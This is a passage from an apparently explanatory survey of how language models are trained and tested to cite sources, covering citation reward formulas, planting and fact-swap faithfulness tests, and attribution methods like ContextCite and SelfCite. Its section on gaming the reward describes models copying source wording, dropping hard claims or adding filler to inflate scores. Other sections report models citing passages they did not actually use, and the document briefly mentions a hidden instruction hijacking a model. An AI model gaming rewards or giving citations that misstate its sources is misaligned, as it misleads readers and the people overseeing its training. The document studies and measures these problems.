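- **Correctness:** the answer gains a fixed weight for each key fact it contains and loses the same weight for each one it lacks.
- **Citation recall:** it gains the weight for each sentence that its cited passages support and loses it for every other sentence.
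- **Citation precision:** it gains the weight for each relevant citation, by ALCE's rule, and loses it for every other citation.

All three weights were 0.2. Suppose a question has three key facts, and the answer has two sentences and three citations.

| Reward | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Two of three facts present | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Citation recall | One of two sentences supported | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
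| Citation precision | Two of three citations relevant | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.4 |

Under ALCE's rule, both relevant citations must belong to the supported sentence.

The usual approach gives the model a single reward at the last token of the answer, which doesn't show which citation was bad. Huang and colleagues instead gave the reward for each citation at its closing bracket and the reward for each sentence at its last token. They still gave the reward for correctness at the end of the answer, since a long answer has no clear boundary between one fact and the next.

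They also tried a form of best-of-n sampling that trains the model on the winning answers. With a single score, the model wrote 16 complete answers and kept the best. With separate scores, it built the answer sentence by sentence. At each step, it wrote two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers and kept the best eight of the resulting 16, so a good opening could survive even if one of its continuations was poor.

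The table shows the results on ELI5. Before this training, the model had a citation recall of 49.7 and a precision of 45.7.

| Training method (ELI5) | Recall, single score | Recall, separate scores | Precision, single score | Precision, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| Training on selected answers | 54.1 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| Selected answers, then reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 60.2 |

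Separate scores helped most when the model was choosing sentences to train on. Placing rewards on individual tokens barely changed recall but improved precision, especially after the selection stage. With both stages, the model cited better than ChatGPT, which scored 50.9 and 47.6.

Some of the gain from selection may come from using the same checker that graded the results, whereas reinforcement learning used a smaller one to save time.

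On ASQA, the full method raised recall only from 74.8 to 77.8, but it raised precision from 68.0 to 76.3 and correctness from 35.6 to 40.1. Recall on QAMPARI barely changed, from 18.7 to 19.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on all three datasets together favoured full sentences over QAMPARI's lists. When they trained a model on QAMPARI alone, its recall rose from 16.1 to 21.4.

### Leaving out a reward

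To see what each reward contributed, Huang and colleagues trained models on one dataset at a time, using only the selection method.

| Rewards used | ASQA correctness | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 11.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 13.6 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 11.2 | 62.9 | 58.5 |

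Training with only the correctness reward lowered citation recall on ASQA by 28 points and raised correctness by one point. Answers also grew longer on all three datasets, as training pushed the model to include more of the expected facts. On QAMPARI, the model found more of the expected answers (23.1% compared with 17.5%), but a smaller share of the items it listed were correct (18.1% compared with 20.7%). With only the citation rewards, it found 12.6% of the expected answers.

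The rewards conflict most clearly on ELI5, where the retrieved passages contained only 9.1% of the expected claims. ChatGPT's answers contained 13.5%, so it must have supplied some from memory. Under the formula, adding a missing fact raises the correctness reward by 0.4. The model loses 0.2 if no passage supports the new sentence, and another 0.2 if it adds an irrelevant citation. Its net gain is therefore 0.2 if it states the unsupported fact without a citation, and zero if it adds an irrelevant one.

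Training did not fully teach the model this. Huang and colleagues looked through 30 answers from the final model, ten from each dataset, and sorted the citation errors. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors:

- In 12 errors (63%), the model misread what it cited. Ten involved a single passage and two involved combining passages.
- In six (32%), it cited irrelevant passages, for example when it answered from memory because the search had found nothing useful.
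- In one (5%), it reported a fact correctly but gave the wrong passage number.

In one misreading, a passage described *Kiske*, a solo album by the singer Michael Kiske, and the model listed Kiske as a band. In another, one passage reported that 34 former Purdue football players had received all-star recognition, and a second that four Purdue players were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The model wrote that four "of these players" were in the Hall of Fame, but neither passage establishes that the four were among the 34. A checker that compares this sentence only with the second passage would probably accept it, because the sentence alone doesn't show who "these players" are.

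The final model also cited better on ExpertQA, which it had not been trained on. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, compared with 59.4% for the version trained with a single score. But the share of factual claims hardly changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, so the training had improved support without making the answers more accurate.

### A judge model as the source of the reward

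ALCE's questions come with key facts to look for in an answer, but requests for research reports usually don't. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers. The agent's main reward came from a judge model that scored each answer against a rubric for that question. Another model wrote the rubric's first criteria from search results and added new ones throughout training by comparing the agent's answers.

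The agent wrote eight answers to each question, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

Smaller rewards covered searching, formatting and citations. The agent marks each claim it wants to support and attaches the identifiers of the snippets it retrieved. To calculate the citation reward, the system splits the answer into claims and gives each one two scores:

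- **Recall** follows LongBench-Cite's scale of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge decides that it doesn't need one, and 0 if it does.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation scores 1.

The two scores give an F1 for each claim, and the whole answer then receives:

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

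A citation resolves if its identifier belongs to a snippet that the agent actually retrieved. Take an answer with four claims.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Linking sentence, no citation needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factual claim with a missing citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mean F1 is 0.67. If every citation resolves, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

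Shao and colleagues used this reward for the first 650 of 4,000 training steps. They switched it off because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge greatly slowed training. Citation quality later dropped, so they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to the end.

The next table shows citation quality on SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature. The two middle rows come from *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the share of the benchmark's own criteria that the answers met.

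| DR Tulu | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| After 1,000 steps | Off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| After 1,900 steps | Still off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| After 4,000 steps | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in citations came in the first 1,000 steps. Recall then fell while the answers became more complete, and it had not recovered by the end. The decline is small, though, and the two papers' scores for the same version can differ by about a point.

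Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting the training run in two at step 650 and removing the reward from one version. After another 650 steps, the version that kept the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, and the version without it averaged 61.2. They conclude that the rubric was responsible for most of the overall gains. But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that removing it for the next 650 did no harm, and leaves open how well the agent would have learned to cite if it had never had the reward.

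The improvement probably didn't come just from adapting to one judge's preferences, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers during training and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them on SQAv2. The judge also didn't have to be stronger than the agent. Shao and colleagues tried using Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from, both to judge answers and to write criteria. The average rose from 53.9 to 58.3 in 1,000 steps. With the GPT models, it rose to 59.6.

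### Building the question around the evidence

A judge can only check what its criteria mention. DR Tulu's system starts with a question and derives the criteria from it, so the criteria may omit things a good answer needs. DeepRubric, a training framework by Zhu and colleagues, reverses the order. A language model divides a broad topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps those that documents in a fixed collection can answer. It then combines some of the narrowest questions into one research question and derives the criteria from the same evidence. A second model, GPT-5.1, checked each result, revising 91.5% and rejecting 7.9%, which left 9,064 questions with about seven criteria each.

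To test the criteria directly, Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version 93.9% of the time under DeepRubric's criteria, and 86.8% of the time under criteria written from the question and search results.

In the total reward, the rubric counts for 50%, formatting and citations for 20% each, and searching for 10%. The citation reward keeps DR Tulu's score for each claim but replaces the simple share of citations that resolve with:

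V × M × (0.7 + 0.1 × D + 0.2 × N)

V is the share of citations that resolve. M is the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful, at least about four words and 18 characters. D measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer. N is the number of different sources cited divided by six, capped at 1.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's citation precision on SQAv2 from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. After about 750 GPU-hours of training, the model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks. On the same benchmarks, DR Tulu's 1,900-step version averaged 68.2 after about 9,700 GPU-hours, and its final version averaged 69.8 after about 27,000. Zhu and colleagues kept the same mix of rewards in all their comparisons of criteria, so the separate effect of the new citation formula is unknown.

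### Rewards with a known right answer

Some citation tasks need no judge because the developers already know the correct source. *ATTRICITE* hides a citation in a scientific paper and has a model search for the cited work. The reward is 1 if the model picks that work and 0 otherwise.

The model made eight attempts at each of 350 training passages. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a passage if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Accuracy still rose from 49.4% to 59.8%, mostly because the model searched better. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. A much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

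The model can choose only a paper that its search has returned, so it can't invent one. The search leaves out the paper that the passage came from, since its bibliography would give away the answer. But the reward counts only the paper cited in the passage as correct, even when another would support the claim equally well.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, applied the idea to images of pages. Their model finds a page, crops it in steps to the part that matters, then answers the question and draws a box around the evidence. Two rewards compare its choices with a region that annotators have marked:

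- For the last crop, the reward is the area it shares with the correct region, divided by the area of the correct region.
- For the final box, the reward is the shared area divided by the total area that the box and the correct region cover together.

The first reward discourages the model from cropping out evidence, but it gives a perfect score to a crop that keeps the whole page. The second reward discourages the model from citing the whole page. If the evidence fills a tenth of the page, a box around the whole page scores only 0.1.

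The total reward also covers finding the page early and giving the right answer, and it is zero if the model skips a required step. Zhao and colleagues report that their system's citations overlapped with the correct region 26% more than those from ordinary retrieval. That figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. They attribute an average increase of 5.9% in answer accuracy to the citation rewards.

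These rewards are harder to exploit than a judge's opinion, but they need a labelled source for every training question. Published papers already contain such labels, while annotators usually have to label image regions.

### How a model can game the reward

There are some signs that models game the support reward during training. Huang and colleagues found that their model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages after training, and copying is a safe way to earn this reward. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying as an example of a habit a model may develop to raise its citation precision.

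A model can also drop claims that are hard to support. On ExpertQA, answers from Huang and colleagues' model shrank from an average of 3.4 sentences to 2.9 as the share of supported sentences rose. The model may have learned to make fewer and easier claims, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The version trained with a single score also improved, though its answers got slightly longer.

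When Shao and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on examples, the resulting agent earned a higher reward during training than DR Tulu but performed far worse on the benchmarks. They suspect that it learned behavior that the training judge scored highly but other judges did not. Among versions with the same starting point, though, a higher reward usually meant better benchmark results.

The reward formulas also allow other shortcuts, although none of these papers reports a model using them. Huang and colleagues add up rewards instead of averaging them, so every extra supported sentence with one relevant citation adds 0.4, even if it only repeats an earlier fact. Citing a second passage with the same information adds another 0.2.

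DR Tulu's formula averages over claims, so length alone doesn't raise the reward, but filler can. In the example with four claims, adding four linking sentences that need no citation would raise the mean F1 from 0.67 to 0.83 and the reward from 0.80 to 0.90, without adding any information. An obvious claim also counts as much as the main finding. The judge gets all the snippets for a claim together, so an irrelevant citation beside a good one may not lower the reward. An answer whose citations all resolve but support none of its claims still receives a reward of 0.4.

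A separate reward for content is the most important defence. Without one, Huang and colleagues' model left out more of the expected facts. In DeepRubric, where citations count for only 20% of the total, the same filler would add about 0.02. Even this small difference could affect which answers the model learns from if they are otherwise equally good, because GRPO compares rewards only within a group of answers.

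DeepRubric sets a minimum length for cited claims, which stops a model from earning credit by citing tiny fragments, and its limit of six sources removes the incentive to add more than that. But DeepRubric still rewards a model for citing six sources on a question that needs only two, and it doesn't penalise uncited filler. SelfCite balances the lengths of the good and bad citations in its training pairs so that the model doesn't simply learn to cite more text.

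Developers can also change the criteria as new habits appear. Shao and colleagues tried this on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. At first, the only criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion did not penalise. When the researchers let another model add criteria during training, it added a penalty for the code, and the code became less common.

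None of these measures corrects the checker's own mistakes. Those mistakes already inflated the scores when Gao and colleagues picked the best of four answers on ALCE, and reinforcement learning can exploit them further. A second judge can reveal biases specific to the first, as on SQAv2, but both may miss the same errors. Developers therefore still need people to check a sample of the trained model's citations against their sources.

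## Do models cite the sources they actually used?

A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Neither reading the answer nor running an entailment checker can detect this, so researchers have to change what the model reads and see how it responds. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write a different statement, or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

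### Planting a few words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model five Wikipedia passages with each question from the Natural Questions dataset. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. The researchers took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

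| Document that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That rate comes from a test designed to attract a citation, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test does show that a citation is an unreliable record of where an answer came from, but a citation that moves to another passage doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the answer in the original passage and then chosen what to cite by matching words.

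*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

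The study also checked what the model would have cited without the planted words. This comparison matters most for passages already cited elsewhere in the answer. After planting, the new answer cited such a passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of cases. The researchers had chosen these passages because the original answers cited them, which made the original rate 100%, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had copied, the rate was 11 to 20%.

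Rewarding a model for correct answers did not help. The study compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one question set. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they were trained to. The result still makes sense because the agents' rewards did not depend on their citations.

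A more charitable interpretation of the planting test is that the model could be following instructions clumsily when it cites the altered passage. The prompt tells it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words. Nobody has checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a version of the first test. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model reported the false number, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. One model wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, the false date in the altered passages. It also wrote that the Seljuk Empire began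 in 1037, and cited two passages in which the year had been changed to 1866.

| Model (on ASQA) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

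The models added citations to claims from memory at about the same rate as to claims from the passages, so readers can't tell from a citation where a claim came from. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often than smaller ones, but Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Ignoring an absurd date is good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The largest model often gave the false date but objected to it. When asked about the last season of *Jersey Shore*, it repeated the altered year, 2029, and warned that the source might contain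 an error.

Small mistakes in the experimental setup can also inflate the result. At first, Abbas and colleagues left the original date in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test cannot show whether a model uses its memory or the source when the two agree, as they usually do. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. With the original passages, either memory or the passage would have been enough to produce the right number for those claims.

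Given one claim from the model's memory and one from the passages, an entailment checker picked out the memory claim about half the time, no better than chance. A good checker should have caught the memory claims, because the altered passages contradicted them, so the failure also shows that this checker overlooks changed numbers. Abbas and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, but that is true of ordinary answers and not of this experiment.

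### How a model decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce citations. They gave it simple questions, each with a one-sentence document that was either relevant, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or about something else. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which pieces changed this preference.

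Much of the decision to cite depended on matching names. An early part of the model marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carries over to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the model's internal state at that word between the two runs could restore or remove the citation, even though the question is identical in both. Many other components also contribute. Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one component typically brought back only 10 to 30%.

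The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. This would explain why a few planted words can move a citation without changing the answer. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. In addition, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was a reliable shortcut. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

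Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the same kind of adjustment raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. These adjustments can add citations where they belong, but they don't make the model rely more on the documents.

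### Scoring each sentence by its influence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignored the model's own citations and measured which parts of its input had influenced a statement. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences and create random versions of the input, each keeping or deleting every sentence with equal chance.
2. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write the same statement.
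3. Convert p to log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but this value can be any number, so it suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit the formula below, where v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing.

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each weight w is the score of one sentence, and b is a constant. A weight of 5 means that including the sentence raises the converted probability by about 5.

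The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, there can be fewer random versions than sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough to score 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect.

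Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the statement's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by the other methods tested. When an instruction hidden in a document successfully hijacked the model, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the cost at 32 times that of writing the answer, although the calculations can run in parallel and scoring further statements in the same answer adds little. They also describe several ways the scores can mislead:

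- Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If "Charlie lives in New York" disappears, a following "he" may seem to refer to someone else.
- A statement can follow from an earlier part of the answer. If the model has already written that a man was born in 1990, "He is 34 years old" may appear to have no source.
- A passage that supports a statement gets a low score if the model already knew the fact. This is correct as a measure of reliance, but it doesn't help a reader who wants evidence.

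### Turning influence into a reward

Researchers at Meta and MIT used the same idea to improve the citations that a model writes. Their method, *SelfCite*, compares how likely a statement is with and without the text it cites. Two measurements make up the reward:

drop = log p(statement given all the text) − log p(statement given all but the cited text)

hold = log p(statement given only the cited text) − log p(statement given all the text)

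A large drop means that the model needed the cited text. A hold near or above zero means that the cited text was enough without the rest. When the two are added, the term for the full text cancels out:

reward = log p(statement given only the cited text) − log p(statement given all but the cited text)

Suppose the statement's log probability is −10 given all the text, −25 without the cited text and −12 given only the cited text. The drop is 15 and the hold is −2, so the reward is 13, which is also −12 − (−25). The statement is therefore about 440,000 times as likely given only the cited text as it is given the rest of the text.

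SelfCite started with LongCite-8B, which had already been trained to cite using machine-written examples, and first used the reward to choose among its citations. For each statement, the model generated ten candidate citations, and SelfCite kept the one with the highest reward, leaving the statement unchanged. Candidates with more than 384 tokens of cited text were excluded unless they cited a single sentence. On average, only about five of the ten candidates were distinct.

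They then used the reward for preference training. For 2,000 questions, they paired the model's original citations with the higher-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. These tended to be slightly longer, so the researchers balanced the lengths by padding the original citation with random nearby sentences whenever it was shorter.

An experiment on HotpotQA shows how much this padding mattered. The last column is the average over all of LongBench-Cite, the benchmark for citing long texts.

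| LongCite-8B | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 84 |
| Trained with padding | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 106 |
| Trained without padding | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 153 |

Training without padding made the citations worse. Padding did not completely solve the problem. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

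On LongBench-Cite, preference training raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and the score reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. The reward was based on LongCite-8B's own probabilities, while GPT-4o graded the citations, so the gain is unlikely to come from exploiting GPT-4o's mistakes.

But GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, not whether the model had relied on it. The results therefore show that rewarding influence improves support, but not whether it makes citations more faithful. Influence and support seem to overlap a good deal. When the researchers used ContextCite's scores to choose citations for Llama-3.1-8B's answers, F1 reached 68.9, compared with 19.7 when they prompted the model to cite.

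### When several passages repeat the same fact

The drop in a statement's probability after deleting a cited passage is weak evidence about whether the model relied on that passage if the same fact appears elsewhere in the input. Suppose two passages give the date in a statement, and the model cites one of them. Deleting that passage leaves the other, so the probability might not drop at all, even if the model took the date from the passage it cited.

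SelfCite's reward can still separate good citations from bad ones in this case. If the statement has a log probability of −12 with the cited passage alone, the reward is −12 − (−10), or −2. If the cited passage were irrelevant and the log probability were −25, the reward would be −15. Citing both copies would give a much higher reward, because deleting both lowers the log probability to −25. The reward therefore encourages a model to cite every copy of a fact, even when one is enough for the reader.

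ContextCite handles repetition slightly better, since some of its random versions lack the other copies. Deleting one copy affects the answer only when all the others are already gone. That is true in half the versions when there are two copies, but in only one in 16 when there are five, and each copy's score shrinks accordingly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear formula to have trouble with repetition and suggested testing its predictions on some versions not used to fit it.

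*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the problem in long documents with text and charts. In 41 to 56% of the items tested for it, covering the one region marked as evidence didn't change the answer, but covering every copy of the fact did. Someone who covered only that region would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the fact. Covering every copy would avoid this error, but it requires finding them all first and still won't show which copy the model used.

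A large drop is therefore reasonable evidence that a model relied on a piece of text, but a small drop doesn't show that it ignored the text. Abbas and colleagues found that deletion was also a poor way to tell whether a claim came from memory or from reading. Given a pair of claims, SelfCite's drop score correctly identified the one from memory 59% of the time and its hold score 67% of the time, on average across six models. ContextCite, tested on one model, was correct 51% of the time, though none of these methods was designed for the task.

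Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, at 79%. But this mainly shows whether the model can produce a fact without the passages, and a model that can may still take the fact from a passage. When Abbas and colleagues used the comparison to flag suspect claims, more than half of the flags were false alarms.

### Reading the source from attention

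As a model processes each token, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information the heads take from each. A single pass produces the weights, with no deletions, so using them to look for a source takes little compute, but it is not always reliable. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but much worse on Phi-3-mini.

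*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses only selected attention heads and works on long documents that mix text and images. To choose the heads, the researchers took 90 questions with known evidence, replaced that evidence with material from another document, and kept the heads whose attention to that spot fell most. The method averages these heads' attention over each image and stretch of text, and cites any whose average exceeds a threshold set on the same 90 questions.

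| Evidence needed | F1, prompting Qwen3-VL-30B to cite | F1, attention in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.485 | 0.596 |
| Image only | 0.617 | 0.776 |
| Text and image | 0.493 | 0.582 |

The method used attention to locate evidence in about two seconds per question, compared with 16 for prompting, and its results were competitive with those of GPT-5.4. However, the 608 test questions came from only 20 documents. The scores also measure agreement with labelled evidence, and the model did not write the answers it was finding sources for, so the test cannot show what a model relies on when it writes its own answer.

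Repeated facts are a problem for attention too. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that attention can look stable while giving too much credit to duplicates. Its method, RISE, credits a passage only for information that the rest of the input can't supply. This avoids counting the same fact twice, but a passage the model used can receive almost no credit if another passage repeats its information.

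## Can a model check and repair its own citations?

A model can reread its cited answer and judge whether the citations support its claims, but if it misread a passage while writing, it may misread it again while checking. Some developers therefore train the model to criticise its citations, using judgements from other models. Others only prompt it to criticise its draft, or have it search for new evidence first, as RARR does before editing a finished text.

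### Scoring each sentence during writing

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to judge their own sentences. They added special tokens to the models' vocabulary, which a model writes among its ordinary words to record four judgements:

- **Retrieval:** whether a search would help with the next sentence, or whether the model can continue with evidence it already has.
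- **Relevance:** whether a passage contains useful information for the request.
- **Support:** whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all.
- **Usefulness:** how helpful the response is, from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it is true.

GPT-4 made the original judgements, labelling about 4,000 to 19,000 examples of each kind. Asai and colleagues trained a critic model on these labels and used it to insert the tokens into about 146,000 training answers. The main model learned to write the answers and tokens together, so it doesn't need the critic after training. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind and agreed with 90% of those about support.

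In use, the model reads five passages separately and writes a possible next sentence from each. It then ranks the candidates by the probabilities it gives to the judgement tokens, so a confident "fully supported" counts for more than a hesitant one. The support score is the probability of full support plus half the probability of partial support. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.8. By default, the total is:

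score = probability of the sentence + relevance + support + 0.5 × usefulness

Relevance is scored from 0 to 1, and usefulness from −1 to 1. If two candidates are equally probable as sentences, only the judgements distinguish them.

| Candidate | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total, support weight 1 | Total, support weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

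Candidate B scores higher with the default weights, but A scores higher when support counts double. On ASQA, raising the support weight improved citation precision but made the answers less fluent. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent answers often contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. An operator can adjust this balance without retraining the model.

With the default weights, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model had a citation precision of 66.9 and a recall of 67.8 on ASQA, and the larger model reached 70.3 and 71.3. ChatGPT did better than either model on both measures in ALCE's own results, although Asai and colleagues list it at 65.1 and 76.6, which would put Self-RAG ahead on precision. Self-RAG's answers were also less correct, scoring 30.0 and 31.7 compared with 40.7 for ChatGPT.

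It is hard to tell how much of this performance comes from self-criticism. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same answers, without passages or judgement tokens, had a precision of 5.0 and a recall of 7.5. But that model had not been trained to write from passages, whereas Self-RAG writes each sentence from a single passage, so the passage to cite is already determined. More direct evidence comes from a test on 150 ASQA questions, in which removing the support score from the ranking made the results worse. The retrieval judgement did not affect the citation results, because Asai and colleagues set the model to search every time.

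### Diagnosing and rewriting a finished answer

Self-RAG chooses among candidate sentences but doesn't return to a completed answer. *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to write a full answer, label each of its citations, and then write a corrected answer. It uses three labels:

- **Mismatch:** the passage doesn't support the sentence.
- **Irrelevance:** the passage supports the sentence but has no bearing on the question.
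- **Correct:** neither problem applies.

To build training examples, the developers had the model write a first attempt. AlignScore, the small checker that CaLF also used, flagged mismatches, and a second model that scores relevance flagged irrelevant citations. GPT-4o then wrote a correction based on these labels. The developers kept an example only if the correction met minimum scores for citations and correctness and scored higher than the first attempt on both. After one round of fine-tuning, the model wrote further examples itself, and the two checkers replaced its labels with their own.

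Reinforcement learning followed, with three kinds of reward:

- **Diagnosis:** the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of citations. Three correct labels out of four earn (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5.
- **Quality:** 1 if an answer reaches set levels of citation F1 and correctness, and −1 if it doesn't. This applies to both the attempt and the correction, but the attempt has lower thresholds.
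- **Improvement:** 1 if the correction is at least as good as the attempt on both measures, and −1 otherwise.

The table shows the results for MistralOrca-7B, the stronger of the two models tested.

| Method (MistralOrca-7B) | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 40.2 | 55.6 | 20.8 | 43.3 |
| CaLF | 41.7 | 81.5 | 18.4 | 73.1 |
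| FineRef | 43.1 | 84.9 | 21.4 | 76.3 |

FineRef beats CaLF by only about three points in citation F1, and CaLF's scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on ASQA and 4.2 on ELI5 across three training runs. FineRef's more distinctive result is that it improved citations without making answers less correct, whereas CaLF reduced correctness on ELI5.

On ASQA, correction raised the citation F1 of FineRef's first attempts from 77.4 to 84.7 and their correctness from 38.6 to 43.1. But the first attempts were worse than CaLF's single answers on both measures, so more than half of the improvement in citations only made up for a weaker start. The rewards may be partly responsible, since they set a lower standard for the first attempt, and a poor attempt is easier to improve. The model also gets the full improvement reward when it copies its first attempt unchanged.

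The developers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of FineRef (ASQA) | Correctness | Citation F1 |
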